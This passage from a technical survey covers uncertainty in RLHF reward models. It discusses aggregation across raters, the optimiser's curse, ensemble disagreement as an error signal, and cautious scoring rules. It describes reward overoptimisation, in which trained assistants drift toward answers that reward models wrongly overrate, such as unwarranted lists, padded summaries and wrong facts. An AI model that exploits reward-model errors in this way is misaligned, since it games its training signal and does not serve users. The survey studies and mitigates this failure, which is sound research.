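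Normalising can also let an option that would never be the best choice change the decision. If the original table had a fourth, botched edit, scoring −50 for a user who wants a trim and 0 for one who wants a summary, the trim model's standard deviation would rise from about 4 to about 24. This would shrink that model's influence so much that variance voting, with the spread measured on this one decision, would switch from the moderate cut to the summary. Arrow's theorem, which Ecoffet and Lehman cite, implies that a deterministic voting rule must sometimes let irrelevant options affect the result or reject an option that everyone prefers, unless it lets one voter decide everything.

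These remedies seem worse than the problem when there is one user and the ensemble was trained on one dataset, because the models' scores already share a rough unit and rescaling removes information about stakes. The case for voting is much stronger when the models come from sources with no shared unit.

### An average over people is a compromise

The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 could describe the assistant's belief about one user, or the shares of users who want each edit. If this user writes "one page, please", the assistant's belief should shift sharply towards the summary, while the estimated population shares hardly change. A developer who averages over the population without considering what each user writes gives everyone the moderate cut, and more data only makes the estimates of the shares more precise.

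Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that once raters truly disagree, fitting a single reward model aggregates their preferences, whether or not its developers see it that way. The Borda ranking that a Bradley-Terry fit produces tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate, which critics of the Borda rule say rewards blandness.

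The ranking also depends on which responses are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of users consistently prefer a trim to a summary and 40% consistently prefer the summary. The trim ranks first. Then a copy of the summary with one typo is added, which everyone ranks just below the original. The trim still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the original summary wins 40% against the trim and 100% against its copy. Its average is 70%, so it now ranks first even though no user's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a realistic worry because language models produce many near-duplicates.

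Many developers instead record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the procedure then becomes the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. The trim would still rank first, and the 40% who want a summary would have no effect on the result. Neither ranking is an estimate of what a particular user wants.

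### When two sources contradict each other

Conflict can also arise within one person. In an example from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One learning method infers her reward function from her words and another from her choices, and each produces a confident estimate. Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods. But if at least one method rests on a false assumption, every candidate reward function fits one of the sources badly, so all the products are tiny, and normalising them can produce a posterior that means very little.

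Adding the two reward functions hides the conflict between them. In another of their examples, an assistant is booking one of four flights for Alice: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour. Her words imply penalties of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour, while her past bookings imply 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The sum selects the $2 flight, but doubling the scale of the reward function inferred from her words changes the choice to the $6 flight. Either way, the assistant has a single reward function and no sign that it should check with Alice.

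Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer a broader distribution over reward functions. *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD) combines behaviour instead of scores. It draws a mixing proportion at random and simulates agents that follow the first reward function in that share of runs and the second in the rest. It then fits one reward function to all the runs, as if a single person had produced them. Repeating this gives the distribution. They proved that a nearly optimal agent following any of the resulting functions gets at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two original functions.

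MIRD's guarantee is modest, and it gives no protection if both sources are wrong. In a simulated kitchen, one source gave 3 points for cake and none for toast, the other gave 3 for toast and none for cake, and both gave 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both require dough, while pasta uses the flour directly. Using MIRD's distribution, the agent made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but used up the flour. A variant, MIRD-IF, lets each source be wrong about each food separately. The agent using MIRD-IF left the flour alone because this distribution allows that Alice may want only pasta.

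The kitchen experiments also included rewards on unequal scales. Toast was always worth 1 point in one source, while cake was worth between 0.01 and 0.7 in the other. The larger reward overrode the smaller one less often with MIRD and MIRD-IF than with the five other methods, though the agent sometimes did nothing when it should have made dough.

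## Does disagreement between reward models reveal their errors?

Suppose the scores do share a scale, so that averaging them over an ensemble is meaningful. The assistant writes a hundred versions of the shortened report, scores each one and sends the user the version with the highest score, which is called *best-of-n sampling*. That version is probably better than most of the others, but its score is probably too high, because a version can come first either by being good or by having an error that raises its score.

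Averaging the scores from an ensemble of reward models could cancel some of their errors, and the spread of the scores might show which responses have large errors. Both benefits depend on the models making different mistakes, but reward models trained in the usual way share many of theirs.

### The highest score is usually too high

Decision analysts call this problem the *optimiser's curse*. In the extreme case, all hundred versions are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the largest of a hundred such errors averages about 2.5, so the winner's score overstates its quality by about 2.5 points. With ten versions the overstatement would be 1.5 points, and with ten thousand it would be 3.9.

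Averaging several reward models shrinks the errors before the search starts. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how much. If each of J models has error variance σ², and the errors of any two models have an average correlation of ρ, then the error in their mean has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

If four reward models have independent errors with variance 1, the error in their average score has variance 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. The top-scoring candidate out of a hundred is then overrated by about 1.25 points. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the variance is 0.85 and the top candidate is overrated by about 2.3 points, only slightly less than with a single model. Adding more models with equally correlated errors would barely help, since even infinitely many would overrate the top candidate by about 2.2 points.

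Afrin and Shihab also prove that if the error in the mean has variance v and extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the average overstatement from K candidates is at most √(2v · ln K), apart from any constant that applies to every response to the prompt. Searching ten thousand candidates instead of a hundred raises this limit by about 40%, while raising the correlation between the models' errors from 0 to 0.8 in an ensemble of four nearly doubles it.

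### A correct posterior mean would be right on average

If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring version of a hundred scores about 3.5 points above average, half of it from quality and half from error. An assistant that knew both standard deviations would halve each score's distance from the average, and its estimate for the winner would then be right on average.

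The posterior mean makes this correction automatically. For every response y, r̄(y) is the expected quality of y given the data D. The search uses only D and scores computed from it, so once D is fixed, the winner ŷ is one particular response, and r̄(ŷ) is the expected quality of that response too:

E[r_θ(ŷ) − r̄(ŷ) | D] = 0.

This holds however many candidates the assistant searches. In the extreme case above, an assistant that knew all the versions were equally good would give them equal posterior means, and no version could win by luck. The guarantee holds only on average over the possible values of θ, so a particular winner may still be worse than expected. It also requires the right prior and the right model of how people choose.

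The correction is larger where the evidence is weaker. Suppose a version that resembles the training data scores 2, with error variance 1, and an unfamiliar version scores 3, with error variance 4. If quality has prior mean 0 and variance 1, their posterior means are 2/(1 + 1) = 1 and 3/(1 + 4) = 0.6. The familiar version ranks higher without a separate penalty for uncertainty.

An ordinary ensemble doesn't make this correction. Training pushes each member to fit the comparisons closely, so each would give the strange version a score near 3, and their average would also be near 3. Varying the random seed shows how much the scores depend on chance during training. A posterior would also have to cover reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well but that no training run produces.

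### What the scores alone can't show

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the scores from an ensemble of reward models can detect an error that all the models share. For example, if every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if users liked lists one point more and every model were right. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measure of quality or some further assumption about the errors.

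Disagreement measures only the part of the errors that differs between members. If the members have no constant offsets relative to each other, the expected variance of their scores for a response is σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J. For four members with unit error variance, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of scores across members | Variance of the error in their mean |
|---|---|---|
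| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The ensemble whose members agree more closely has the less accurate mean. A developer who assumed the correlated members were independent would estimate from their spread that the mean has a standard error of about 0.22, but it is actually 0.92.

The table compares two ensembles, but within a single ensemble, disagreement could still help identify the responses with the largest errors, provided that shared and individual errors tend to be large on the same responses. We can only find out whether they do by running experiments.

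### Comparing disagreement with known errors

Gleave and Irving first ran a practical test with people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. If disagreement identifies the comparisons for which a reward model most lacks information, then asking people about those comparisons, a strategy called *active learning*, should improve the model fastest. Their algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human answer for the one that looked most informative, until it had 4,096 answers. Picking the comparison with the most disagreement did no better than picking at random, and neither did two other selection rules. A similar method had earlier helped in around three quarters of the simulated robot and Atari tasks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*.

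Active learning can fail even if the uncertainty estimates are good, for instance when all the comparisons are about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving ran a more direct test. They trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its choice probabilities as the truth. They then drew artificial choices from those probabilities and trained ensembles on a subset of them, which let them calculate the exact error for every comparison. They measured the rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if both put the comparisons in the same order and 0 if they were unrelated. It was 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at best 0.36, with 42 members, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

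Yet the reward models' overall predictions on the human data were well *calibrated*: among summaries that a model gave a 70% chance of winning, about 70% won. Both findings can be true because a choice probability doesn't separate epistemic uncertainty from noise in people's answers. In this dataset the noise was large and varied a lot between comparisons, so it often obscured the epistemic uncertainty.

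The largest model in the study had only 1.3 billion parameters, and summarising is a narrow task, so the figure of 0.36 may not apply to current reward models. Gleave and Irving's explanation has held up better. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network.

### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues tested that explanation by pretraining five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. The researchers fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

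The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest summarisation models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models also overrated responses chosen by other models from the same pretraining run, scoring them clearly higher than models from other runs did.

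The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models and used their mean scores to choose among summaries. Summaries chosen by an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those of the original policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for the average single model. The researchers judged the summaries with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, which may share some of the same errors. A separately trained language model gave broadly similar results, although it detected more overoptimisation when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n sampling.

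So pretraining diversity helps, and the gain is modest. Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for errors that survived even in the more diverse ensembles, and found several:

- In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble's mean, around half the assistant's answers were lists. The same happened with three of the five members on their own.
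- Summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they had in common with the source text. Raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
- Reward models that checked whether summaries were factually consistent favoured short ones that left out numbers.

The comparisons did not support a strong preference for lists, but most members of the ensemble rewarded lists anyway. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between responses they have learned to score high and those they have learned to score low. Reinforcement learning moves the assistant's answers far from that boundary, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

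### What a wide spread can mean

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, reported that ten reward models trained on about 50,000 comparisons disagreed widely. When the models scored the preferred responses in four standard test sets, the variance across models ranged from 3 to 14, with a median above 3 in every set. A variance of 4 means that scores typically lie about 2 points from their mean, and a 2-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance of winning a comparison. The gaps between preferred and rejected responses also varied from model to model, so the arbitrary constant that each model may add to all its scores for a prompt can't explain the whole spread.

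These models were much less independent than ten separate networks would have been. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), a later version of the work, describes them as ten linear layers on top of a single frozen copy of Gemma-2B, a small language model. The layers were trained together for only half a pass through the data. Fitting a linear layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so with a little regularisation and enough training, all ten layers would reach the same weights. Much of the measured spread may therefore be left over from the layers' random starting weights. Neither paper tested whether responses with a wider spread had larger errors.

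Randomness left over from initialization can be useful if developers control it. *RewardUQ* trains ensembles of small heads with a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting point. Training on comparisons makes the heads agree on the features that the comparisons constrain, while they still differ on the rest. Their disagreement then behaves roughly as uncertainty from lack of data should, but only if training runs long enough for the heads to reach that agreement.

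### Error bars from the last layer

A Bayesian last layer, which treats only the network's final layer as uncertain, needs just one trained model. Its error bars can widen in unfamiliar regions where the members of an ensemble would all agree.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a closely related formula. If φ is the list of features that the network computes for a response, the uncertainty is

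b · √(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ), where M = λI + Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over all the responses in the training comparisons, λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the overall scale. A response with features similar to those in the training comparisons gets a narrow error bar. The proof that the error bar bounds the error, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network.

They tested the formula on responses that an assistant produced during reinforcement learning, where developers most need it. A 13-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the preferences used to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The assistant then optimised the smaller model's score. The formula's uncertainty estimate grew as the gap between the two models' scores grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which together are about as large as the 7-billion-parameter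 one, tracked the gap less well. On Reddit summaries, this disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap, even with five models.

The result is encouraging because it covers optimised responses. But both reward models came from the LLaMA family, so any mistake they shared would not count as an error. The gap and the uncertainty also both tended to grow as training went on, so they could be correlated even if the uncertainty did little to identify the worst responses at a given moment. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) found this problem in ensembles that predict how a physical scene will change. Error and disagreement both grew the further ahead the models predicted, and counting the steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. Among predictions the same number of steps ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 for one step and 0.22 for fifteen.

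The methods also differ in how they measure familiarity. Zhang and colleagues add up the features of individual responses, while the Bayesian last layer in *RewardUQ* adds up the differences between the two responses in each comparison. Suppose the only feature is 1 for lists and 0 for everything else, and λ and b are both 1. After 99 comparisons between two lists, the first method gives a list an uncertainty of 1/√199, or about 0.07, while the second still gives it 1. The second result seems right, because comparing lists with lists can't show whether people like lists. Neither method can capture uncertainty about anything the network's features don't represent.

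### Models that output a distribution

Some reward models output a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. *RewardUQ* classifies this variance as aleatoric. A high variance can show that raters are likely to disagree about a response, which is how Siththaranjan and colleagues intended their distributional models to be used. But the network learns the variance from the same limited data as the mean, so for an unusual response the variance may be just as wrong. A low variance could mean that raters would agree, or that the network has extrapolated badly.

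Banerjee and colleagues asked large language models to estimate the range of ratings a diverse population would give a text's aesthetic value. Their experiments then treated the midpoint of each range as the true reward. This centres every range on the true reward by definition, so the experiments can't show whether real people's ratings would fall inside the ranges.

### Tests on larger models

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: ensembles of small heads, ensembles of lightweight adapters that modify the whole network, random dropout of features, and a Bayesian last layer. It started from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but tested the adapters and dropout only on those with up to 4 billion. Each method gave every response an interval of plausible scores, and a prediction about which of two responses was better counted as confident if their intervals didn't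 overlap. The researchers rewarded confident correct predictions and penalised confident wrong ones.

The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the network's features fixed did much better when the network had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

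For the two model sizes the researchers examined in detail, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error for the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The second figure is less reassuring about calibration than it looks, because the measure penalises a bound only if it falls on the wrong side of the observed frequency. A method that always gave the range from 0% to 100% would have no error. The researchers had also used a limit of 0.01 on this measure when they chose the settings for each method, though on different data.

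Calibration on a fixed benchmark is also weak evidence of calibration on the responses an assistant will pick. In the extreme case at the start of this section, the scores are unbiased across all hundred versions, but the winning version's score is still 2.5 points too high. *RewardUQ* left out optimisation to study the estimates on their own.

Afrin and Shihab did include a search, though with small models. In one test, a combination of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. That figure could be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they prove that random noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. In theory, two judges with independent noise would solve this problem. But the rankings from two judges they tried had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it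 was unclear which judge, if either, measured quality on the open-ended prompts.

Maths problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the answers. In a second test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and reward models chose one. About 37% of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, although a difference that small could be chance. Averaged over all possible panels, using five models instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Using five models more clearly reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's score. None of the other ways of combining the five scores was reliably better than the mean.

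### When the members agree

The clearest evidence on how far to trust disagreement comes from language models that simulate how people would answer questions, not from reward models. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that disagreement within groups of these models was good at detecting errors in the estimated differences between answers. A randomly chosen wrong estimate would show more disagreement than a randomly chosen valid one about 87% of the time. This hardly changed when each model in the group came from a different pretraining family.

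But when the researchers kept only the 80% of estimates with the least disagreement, the share that were wrong fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%. Both percentages exclude estimates that the researchers' statistical test couldn't settle. If such estimates were equally common among those kept and those dropped, nearly all of the dropped fifth were wrong. Strong disagreement would then be excellent evidence of an error, but more than half of the estimates that the models largely agreed on were also wrong.

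## Should the agent be more cautious than the average?

If strong disagreement between reward models is good evidence of an error, an assistant could penalize responses on which the models strongly disagree. Ranking responses by mean reward ignores disagreement. A response that scores 1 under every model in an ensemble has the same mean as one that scores 11 under half of the models and −9 under the rest. A *cautious rule* would rank the first response higher.

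Suppose ten reward models score two possible edits to a user's report. Eight of them give the first edit 2, and the other two give it −3, perhaps because it deletes a section that some users would miss. All ten give the second edit 0.5. The first edit's mean score is 1 and the second's is 0.5, so an assistant that maximises the mean chooses the first despite the two low scores.

### The cautious rules

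Researchers have proposed several ways to give low scores extra weight:

- The *worst-case* rule uses the lowest score from any member.
- The *variance penalty* uses the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- A *lower quantile* is a score near the bottom of the ordering, such as the lower quartile.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst scores, such as the worst quarter.
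- The *entropic* rule uses −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where the average runs over the members and a smaller β means more caution.

All of them give the second edit 0.5, because its scores don't vary. They differ on the first edit:

| Rule | Score of the first edit | Edit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | First |
| Worst case | −3 | Second |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −1 | Second |
| Lower quartile | 2 | First |
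| CVaR, worst quarter | −2 | Second |
| Entropic, β = 1 | −1.4 | Second |

The lower quartile is 2 because only a fifth of the models give the edit a bad score, and it would still be 2 if those models scored the edit −300. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses CVaR instead of a quantile partly for this reason. Finding the policy with the best quantile is also intractable in general, whereas linear programming can find the policy with the best CVaR.

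### An adversary who pays for pessimism

Hahami and colleagues derive the entropic rule from a game. An imaginary adversary replaces the posterior p with a more pessimistic distribution Q and pays a price, β · KL(Q ‖ p), for moving away from p. The response's cautious score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, define Q*(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low scores. Substituting it in gives

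E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is the entropic score.

For the first edit with β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the score −3 from 20% to about 97%. This lowers the expected score to −2.87, and adding the adversary's penalty of 1.45 gives a total of −1.42.

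The other rules appear when β changes or when the scores have a particular shape. As β grows, any change to p becomes too expensive and the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become almost free, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the result is the worst case. In between, the entropic score can be expanded as

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and κ₃ the third central moment, which is negative when the low scores form a long tail. A Gaussian has only the first two terms, so for Gaussian scores the entropic rule is exactly a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

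CVaR has a similar adversary, with a cap on its changes instead of a penalty, though CVaR isn't a limiting case of this formula. For CVaR over the worst quarter, the adversary can multiply any member's probability by at most four. It can therefore raise the two objectors' combined weight from 20% to 80%, which gives a value of 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 2 = −2.

Ten scores of 2 and −3 are far from Gaussian, and the variance penalty then goes wrong as β shrinks:

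| β | Entropic score | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1.4 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −2.6 | −7 |

With β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives the edit −7, although no model scores it below −3. An edit that all ten models scored −3 would have no variance and would get −3, so the assistant would prefer it to the first edit, even though no model scores the first edit lower and eight score it five points higher. This can't happen with the entropic rule or CVaR, because raising a model's score never lowers the result.

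Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance form as a default for small ensembles, since the shape of the tail is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With five members, its typical error is about 71% of its true value. But with a small sample, the direct entropic estimate is too high on average, and a single very low score can dominate it. The variance form is a reasonable default when β is large. When β is small, a developer could at least stop the score from falling below the lowest member's.

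They also use the same β for the penalty on the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy, which they say is for simplicity. But the first penalty determines how far to trust the posterior, and the second determines how far the policy may move. A developer who weakens the KL penalty to allow more varied answers has no reason to want more pessimism about rewards as a side effect.

### The optimistic version

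Reversing two signs gives β log E[exp(r/β)], the rule discussed earlier that treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal. With β = 1, this rule gives the first edit 1.8, so it would rank that edit above one that all ten models scored 1.5. If the models' scores measure value to the user, choosing the first edit gives the user half a point less on average.

Lowering the two objectors' scores from −3 to −30 reduces the mean from 1 to −4.4 but changes the optimistic score by less than 0.01. The inference model estimates how likely the edit is to be optimal, and at a score of −3 that probability is already almost zero, so it has little room to fall. Expected utility depends on how much the user loses, so the optimistic rule isn't another way of computing it.

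When the two settings of β are equal, each rule takes a different average of exp(r/β) across the reward models. The optimistic rule takes the arithmetic mean, averaging the scores gives the geometric mean, and the entropic rule takes the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is at most the geometric mean, which is at most the arithmetic mean, so uncertainty lowers a response's score under the entropic rule and raises it under the optimistic rule, relative to averaging the scores.

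### Lava and gold

The best-known demonstration of caution about rewards is Lavaland, a grid world that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built to study inverse reward design. The designer writes a reward function while looking at a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then has to reach its target on a map where 5% of the cells are lava.

The robot treats a candidate for the true reward as plausible if the written reward would lead to behaviour on the training map that scores well under that candidate. The training map had no lava, so candidates that penalise lava explain the written reward as well as candidates that don't. The robot samples candidates from the resulting posterior and plans for the worst of them.

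In one variation, one of the robot's sensors read a new kind of cell as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took the written reward literally might head for such a cell, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer's reward was fitted directly to those numbers, the cautious robot avoided lava much more reliably than the literal one. Every method did poorly when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

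The researchers calculated the worst case in two ways. One was to use the single candidate that gives the whole route its lowest score. The other was to take the minimum separately at every step, so each step could use a different candidate. Suppose a route crosses two kinds of terrain, one candidate scores them −5 and +5, and another scores them +5 and −5. The route scores 0 under both candidates, but the step-by-step minimum gives a total of −10, which neither candidate would produce.

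The step-by-step version nevertheless worked better. The researchers suggested that this was because they had only a limited sample of candidates. Protecting a whole route requires one sampled candidate that gives low reward to every dangerous terrain, whereas the step-by-step minimum can rely on a different candidate for each terrain. The extra pessimism therefore made up for a poor approximation to the posterior.

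The robot's caution makes it avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that it would avoid "a giant pot of gold" if the designer had never mentioned gold. They expected robots would need to go back to the designer with questions.

### Choosing how much caution to use

Brown and colleagues let the developer set the degree of caution. Their agent maximises

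w · E[value] + (1 − w) · CVaR[value],

where both terms are taken over the posterior on reward functions and w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 1 this is the mean reward, and with w = 0 only the worst cases count.

They tested it on a factory machine with four stages of ageing. Replacing parts is expensive, and leaving them alone is usually cheap but has a small chance of being very costly, especially late in the machine's life. With w = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With w = 0 and CVaR over the worst 1% of 2,000 sampled reward functions, it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two stages before. Compared with w = 1, intermediate values greatly improved the worst cases and lowered the average only slightly.

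"Sometimes" here means at random. Maximising the mean never requires randomness, but a cautious agent can use it to hedge. Suppose the assistant in the original editing example can't make the moderate cut and must choose between the trim and the summary. An agent that maximises its worst-case expected value would toss a coin, which gives it an expected value of 5 with either kind of user. Always trimming has a worst case of 0 but an average of 6. The coin toss has a better worst-case expected value, but it raises the chance that the user gets a worthless edit from 40% to 50%. Rules that score each response separately, as most language-model methods do, avoid this problem.

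In their second experiment, the agent saw someone cross a grid on white cells and had to guess how bad the red cells were. When it tried to protect the absolute value of its route, it took a shortcut over one red cell even at full caution, because white cells might be bad too and the longer route crossed more of them. When it tried to protect its value relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells completely. The effect of caution depended on whether the agent measured its value against the demonstrator's, much as the result of the worst-case rule depends on where zero is set in each reward model.

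A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), explains that an agent compared with a demonstrator can still improve on them where it is confident, while copying them where the posterior is wide. The paper also notes that the entropic rule is easier to optimise with gradients than CVaR because the rule is smooth everywhere.

### Tests with language models

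Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the standard comparison. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and labelled pairs of answers with it. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, sometimes after flipping 25% of them to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter assistant's answers for the ensemble's mean, its minimum, or its mean minus a multiple of the variance. To do this, they either picked the best of up to 12,500 answers or used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

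With best-of-n sampling and flipped labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the gold score by about 75% over the average single model. The gain was similar whether the ensemble used the mean, the worst case or a variance penalty, so little of it came from caution. The percentage also depends on where the reward score's zero is set, which is arbitrary, so win rates against single reward models are easier to interpret. They were 57.8% for the mean, 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The mean led to some overoptimisation towards the end of the search, which the two cautious rules avoided.

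Caution made more difference with PPO. These are the win rates with flipped labels for the smallest and largest reward models:

| Reward models | Optimisation | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million parameters | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

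The PPO win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single model served as the opponent, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but their direction is the same at both sizes. A plausible reason for the gaps is that reinforcement learning on the mean drifted towards answers that some ensemble members overrated, and the variance penalty lowered the reward for those answers. While the assistant optimised the mean, the members' disagreement about its answers grew to 2.5 to 3 times its starting level. With flipped labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%.

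The five reward models still missed some of the same errors, which no rule for combining their scores can correct. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the assistant trained on the worst-case score put Seattle-Tacoma 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle.

Banerjee and colleagues studied how much the results vary between training runs. Their method multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score, so the policy changes least where the reward is most uncertain. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with the method and 80 without, using an ensemble of ten reward models, and scored the results with a larger one. The average true reward was statistically the same (0.34 with the method and 0.31 without), but the share of runs that ended up worse than the original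 model fell from 29% to 5%.

A developer who cares only about the average would be indifferent between these methods, but a developer who can train only once, and has no good way to tell whether the training went wrong, would have a strong reason to choose the cautious method.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalised unusual responses instead of disagreement. They trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for an assistant's ordinary answers. The network predicts these features badly for answers unlike its training data, and its prediction error is the penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, choosing among 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5% accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer answers. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1%.

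This is weaker evidence for caution about rewards than it seems. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 80.3%. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the most typical answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 1.7% for the reward model alone. The reward model helped little or did harm, so almost any method that reduced its influence would have improved the results. Typical answers to maths problems are also often correct, but that may not hold for requests where the best reply is unusual.

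### Caution on top of a KL penalty

The KL penalty already makes the agent cautious, since it keeps the policy close to familiar responses whether or not the reward models agree about them. The evidence is mixed on whether adding a second form of caution helps or is excessive.

In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced performance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) also combines a KL penalty with a worst-case rule, taking the minimum over an ensemble of implied rewards.

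Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the second form is unnecessary. They build the caution into one reward model. At each training step, the model scores several candidate summaries, and training lowers the score of the highest-scoring one relative to a reference summary, while still requiring the model to fit the human comparisons. A summary therefore keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. Choosing summaries with the resulting model raised the win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO with this reward model and no KL penalty moved far from the original policy and still performed well. In their view, adding a KL penalty would exclude good policies merely because they differ from the original.

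A theoretical result favours keeping the KL penalty and dropping the pessimism. Wu, Yang and colleagues proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) that, with a KL penalty, a policy trained on the best-fitting preference model improves with data at the same rate as the best known pessimistic methods. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can't make any response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, which limits how much probability an overrated response can gain.

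The proof assumes that the true preferences are among the models under consideration, which defenders of caution doubt most. Its bound for learning from fresh comparisons also contains the factor exp(1/β), which grows quickly as β shrinks. So the guarantee is most useful when the KL penalty is strong (large β), but the entropic rule with the same β is then close to the mean anyway.

The two forms of caution, a KL penalty and pessimism about rewards, seem to be partial substitutes. Pessimism adds little when the penalty is strong, but corrects more when the penalty is weak and the optimisation is long.

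### Can caution backfire?

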